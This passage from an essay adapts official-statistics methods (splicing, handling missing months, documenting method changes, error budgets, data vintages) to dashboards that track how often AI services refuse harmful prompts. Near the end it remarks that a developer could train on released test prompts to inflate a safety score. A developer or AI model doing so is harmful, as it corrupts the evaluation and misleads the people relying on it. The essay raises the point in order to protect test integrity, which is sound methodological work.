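Suppose the operator has decided to leave 0, 15 and 7.5 as published. The new estimates for the four periods are 0, 15, 5 and 0. To splice the two series, the operator picks an earlier period as the link, takes the change from that period to period 4 in the new estimates, and adds it to the published figure for the link period:

| Link through | Calculation | Figure for period 4 |
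|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0 + (0 − 0) | 0 |
| Period 2 | 15 + (0 − 15) | 0 |
| Period 3 | 7.5 + (0 − 5) | 2.5 |
| Average of all three | | 0.8 |

Both models ended where they began, so the right answer is 0. Linking through the most recent period, which seems the natural choice, gives the worst result here because the operator had tested only model A in period 3.

Statistical offices splice every month, as their window of recent data moves forward. This lets some chain drift back in, but Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2022) note that it is milder than the explosive drift that ordinary chained indexes can show. The UK's Office for National Statistics chose 25-month windows and the average of the links through every month the old and new windows share, because an average is less sensitive to one odd month.

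*Index methodology for transaction data in the Dutch CPI* (Chessa, 2026) describes other ways Statistics Netherlands limits drift. For mobile phones and energy, the window starts each December and grows to 13 months, and the office links every month directly to that December. By the following December, the published change over the year equals the full re-estimate for those 13 months, so no drift from within the year remains. However, 13 months can be too short for seasonal goods or for products that come and go quickly.

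For most other scanner data, the Dutch office uses a 25-month window and links through the month six months earlier. Neighbouring windows share 24 months, so they give similar estimates of the latest monthly change, and a link near the middle of the year also keeps 12-month changes accurate. Chessa found no drift in 12-month changes for the index as a whole. Linking to the figure published a year earlier would preserve each 12-month change exactly, but can make monthly changes very inaccurate because errors in old published figures carry over into new ones.

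Many hosted models won't stay available for 25 months. An operator who needs a fixed series might do better to copy the December method and link each of a year's figures to one period in which they tested as many models as possible.

### The month without prices

A US government shutdown stopped price collection from 1 October to 12 November 2025, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics had no survey prices for October. Its rule was to estimate a missing price from similar items priced in the same month or, if there were none, to carry forward the last known price. It therefore had to carry forward every survey price. According to the Bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, most of its tables show a dash for October. The Bureau still used the carried-forward prices to calculate November's index, so for most goods the November change covered two months.

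The effect on rents lasted longer. The Bureau divides its sample of homes into six groups and visits each group every six months. It converts each group's six-month change in rent into a monthly change by taking the sixth root. For the group due in October, the Bureau copied the rents from the previous visit in April, which produced a change of zero.

Suppose rents rise by a steady 0.3% a month. The index shows no increase for October, so it is about 0.3% too low from October through March, although each monthly change after October is correct. In April the Bureau returns to the October homes and compares their rents with the figures copied for October, which are actually a year old. The formula treats twelve months of increases as if they had happened in six, so April shows a rise of about 0.6% and the index returns to its correct level.

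Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics later recalculated the index in other ways, such as giving October the same change as November or forecasting it from past years. In March 2026 the published 12-month rise in rents was 2.56%, while the alternatives ranged from 2.81% to 3.11%. In April they were all about 2.8%. Because the Bureau doesn't revise the index, the low figures stay in the series. The 12-month changes should therefore be too high between November 2026 and March 2027, when they start from those low figures.

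The Bureau had considered alternatives, but it feared that people might see a last-minute change of method as manipulation, and its computer systems could run only the existing rule in time. The Cleveland Fed's *Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data* (2025) instead gives October and November the same monthly change in the bank's own inflation measures. This makes the two-month total correct, but nobody could calculate that change until the November prices arrived.

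A dashboard has the same choices when an outage or a suspended account prevents a test. Suppose a service refuses 70% of harmful prompts in May, misses June and refuses 76% in July, while similar services rise by 4 points in June:

| Treatment | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the last result forward | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| Use the change in similar services | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| Interpolate once July is known | 70% | 73% | 76% |

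All three end at 76% because the operator compares July's actual result with the estimate for June. Dropping the service in June and linking it back in from July would leave out the 6-point rise, just as the chain left out model B's fall. Carrying the last result forward is a better guess for a snapshot than for an alias.

The rent index recovered because the Bureau could go back to the same homes. The operator will never get a new result from a retired model to correct the estimate, so carrying its last figure forward indefinitely could hide a large change. A sensible rule would allow clearly marked estimates for one or two periods, then remove the model and bring in its successor.

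The shutdown also interrupted the spending survey behind the chained index. Households report three months of spending at a time, so the Bureau expected to lose about two thirds of the reports for August and September 2025. Stockburger and Perrins (2026), in *Addressing missing consumer expenditure data due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations*, explain that the Bureau decided to count each remaining report three times. Two expert panels had advised it to prioritise publishing on time. In simulations that removed the same months from earlier years, the ordinary index rose 2.8% a year under all five treatments of the missing data. An operator with gaps in its usage data can run the same kind of check and use the simplest treatment if every reasonable one gives the same rounded figure.

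### Chile's fall in the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's former *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there. According to Business Recorder, Chile ranked 34th in 2014, the year Michelle Bachelet became president, then fell to 41st, 48th and 57th in the next three years. In January 2018 Paul Romer, the bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile, saying that changes to the method had "conveyed the wrong impression" of business conditions under Bachelet.

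In *Doing Business*, a post on his website, Romer recalculated the Doing Business ranks with one fixed method. He decided in advance to use every variable available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. His chart, as described in Mother Jones' *Paul Romer Explains the “Doing Business” Ranking FUBAR* (2018), shows that with the older method, Chile's rank would have fallen under Bachelet's conservative predecessor and then stayed roughly flat during her term. The published ranks gave almost the opposite impression.

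The Center for Global Development, a research institute, also found much smaller changes for Chile and India when it used a consistent method. World Bank staff replied that the new methods were improvements and that India had genuinely reformed. Both claims may be true, but they would not make the old and new ranks comparable.

Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Another commentary from the Center for Global Development puts the largest differences for Chile at around 10 places and treats them as unimportant. It notes that another World Bank index, one of the few to publish margins of error, has margins equal to 20 to 40 places for a mid-ranking country such as Ecuador. But if the margins in *Doing Business* were anywhere near that large, people shouldn't have read much into Chile's original fall either.

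The recalculations show how the new methods changed Chile's rank, but not why anyone adopted them. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) later examined the more serious problem of improper changes to the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

A dashboard's operator can avoid the Chilean problem by recalculating at least one old period with a new method before publishing results from that method. Suppose last year's average refusal rate was 60% under the old method and 52% under the new one, and this year's is 55% under the new one. The published figure falls by 5 points because the change of method lowers it by 8 points and the rise in the models' refusal rate adds 3. The operator should print the −8 and the +3 next to the 55%.

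### A procedure for building the series

An operator starting from scratch could proceed like this:

1. State the question in one sentence. "How often do the AI services that people use refuse harmful requests?" calls for usage weights. "Are new releases stricter than the ones they replace?" calls for direct comparisons within each model line.
2. Write down the rules for entry, exit, successors and missing results. An entry rule might admit the most-used model from every developer with at least 2% of usage, within a month of its release. An exit rule might remove a hosted model when its provider shuts it down, and an open-weight model only after its usage has stayed below a set level for three periods.
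3. Choose anchors. Half a dozen open-weight models, ranging from very permissive to very strict, would be a reasonable minimum, and the operator should keep its own copies. It should also keep some prompts in every version of the test and present them in exactly the same way each time.
4. Give all the models the same prompts under the same settings, and store every response with the date, the settings, the grader's version and the name of the model that answered.
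5. Publish the overall figure together with its parts, which are the changes in surviving models, replacements, other arrivals and other departures.
6. When the prompts, the grader or the settings need to change, run the old and new versions side by side, and change only one of them at a time if possible.
7. Save a dated copy of the whole series with each release.

If service D in the earlier example is A's successor, then with equal weights the surviving services B and C raise the average by 2.7 points and the replacement of A by D lowers it by 16.7, which gives the total fall of 14 points. Separating the two contributions lets readers see that the fall came from one company's decision.

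The rules need to be set before the results are known because the operator will come under pressure to change them. Diewert imagines a prime minister who dislikes the latest inflation figure and asks the chief statistician to change the weights. The statistician can refuse only by pointing to a criterion that people already accept. Similarly, a laboratory whose new model has done badly might argue that the model belongs to a different product line. A rule published a year earlier on which model succeeds which would settle the dispute.

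### How much error to show

For one model, three sources of error matter most: the choice of prompts, chance variation between attempts, and any link to an older version of the test. Treating them as independent,

$$SE^2=\frac{V}{n}+\frac{W}{nk}+L^2$$

*SE* is the standard error of the refusal rate, *n* the number of prompts and *k* the number of attempts at each. *V* measures how much the model's chance of refusing varies from prompt to prompt, *W* is the average variation between attempts at the same prompt, and *L* is the standard error of the link.

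Suppose a model always refuses 60% of the prompts, always answers 20% and is equally likely to do either with the rest. Its average refusal rate is 70%, *V* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.05. In percentage points, the standard errors are:

| Test | Responses | From prompts | From attempts | From link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, once each | 200 | 2.8 | 1.6 | – | 3.2 |
| 200 prompts, five times each | 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.7 | – | 2.9 |
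| 1,000 prompts, once each | 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.7 | – | 1.4 |
| The same, linked to an old test | 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

If the operator wants to draw conclusions about harmful requests in general, new prompts reduce the error far more than repeated attempts at the same prompts, for the same number of responses. If the operator is comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, much of the error from the choice of prompts cancels out, and repeated attempts become more useful.

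The link causes most of the error in the last row. Every later result shares that error, so the operator should show it separately, perhaps as a shaded band that begins at the link. Readers could then see that two results after the link are easier to compare with each other than with earlier results.

### What an overlap costs

Running two versions together for a month adds little to a year's testing. Suppose an operator tests 12 models every month on 400 prompts, or 57,600 responses a year. Testing all 12 on a second set of 400 prompts for one month adds 4,800 responses, or about 8%. Using only six anchor models would add about 4%, while overlapping all 12 for three months would add 25%. When the grader changes, paying people to label a sample of answers will probably cost more than running the models.

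One month may be enough if the models are snapshots. Two or three months are safer for services that change while keeping the same name, because an unusual month would otherwise permanently skew the link.

Frequent revisions are a bigger problem than any single revision because the errors from linking each version to the last accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, six annual revisions produce a combined error of about 4.9 points, while three revisions over the same period produce about 3.5. But if revisions are too far apart, saturated or leaked prompts may stop measuring anything. Revising every two years, or sooner after a serious leak, seems a fair compromise for most dashboards.

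### When to start a new series

A link is worth making only if it tells readers something. The operator can decide by looking at what the overlap shows:

| What the operator finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The gap between versions is similar for all the anchors | Link |
| The gap varies, but the old models or stored responses are available | Recalculate the old figures |
| The gap varies widely and the old material is gone | Declare a break |
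| The two versions have no models or prompts in common | Declare a break |
| The new version answers a different question | Declare a break |
| The link's error is larger than the changes readers care about | Declare a break |

The last row needs a number. With a standard error of 3 points, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way. If the indicator usually moves by 4 points a year, readers couldn't tell from the link whether the first year after the revision was better or worse than the year before, and a linked chart would look more precise than it is.

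At a break in the series, the operator should end one line and start another, and show both for any period when both versions ran. It shouldn't calculate a change across the break. As NAEP does, it could also continue the old line on a small frozen set of prompts.

### What to keep and what to release

A data vintage is a series exactly as it stood on a given publication date. For models A and B, the vintages would look like this:

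| Published after | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 15 | – | – |
| Period 3 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | – |
| Period 4 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Anyone reviewing a decision made after period 3 can see that the figure available at the time was 7.5. After a few years, the vintages will also show how much revisions tend to change the latest figure, which is useful to know before acting on it.

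Vintages also protect the operator's reputation. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report* says the bank could revise published data in later years to add information or correct errors. That is normal practice, but if a publisher keeps only the latest version, outsiders can't tell a correction from a convenient alteration. A dated copy and a one-line reason for each change would let them check.

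Outsiders can learn much more from individual answers than from summary scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test questions. Each record stores the original question separately from the exact text the model received, and includes the model's settings, so later users can check whether two tests were the same.

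Its analysis of a simple reasoning test shows that an average score can hide patterns in the results. The test had 1,000 questions about which animal another animal was afraid of. The models' results fell into three clusters, mainly according to the right answer, with "sheep" in one, "wolf" in another, and "mouse" and "cat" in the third. Some of the differences between models therefore seem to reflect which animals they tended to name, not how well they reasoned. A similar analysis of a refusal test might find that models were reacting to particular words rather than to the harm in a request.

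Releasing everything risks leaking the prompts into training data. The archive's creators reply that developers can filter out test questions more easily if they know what they are, and that outsiders can investigate suspected leaks only if they have the data. The first argument assumes that developers want to filter the prompts out, but a developer who wanted a better safety score could train on them instead.

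The creators also accept compromises, such as holding some questions back, checking who gets access, and releasing data after a fixed delay. A dashboard could combine all three. With each release it could publish every model's label on every prompt, identifying the prompts only by number and type of harm. Outsiders could then recalculate the averages, try other weights and look for prompts with unusual results. Approved researchers could read the live prompts under an agreement, and everyone could read them once the operator retired them. Answers that contain usable instructions for causing harm should stay restricted even then.

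An operator cannot keep its test prompts fully secret when it tests hosted models, because the provider receives every prompt. To keep an uncontaminated reserve, the operator has to withhold some prompts from commercial services until it needs them, and until then it can try them out only on models it runs itself.

Releasing the models' answers needn't cost much, since the operator has already paid to generate them. The operator still has to convert the files to a common format, check them and store them. Doing this with every release is easier than reconstructing the records years later, when the staff who ran the early tests may have left.
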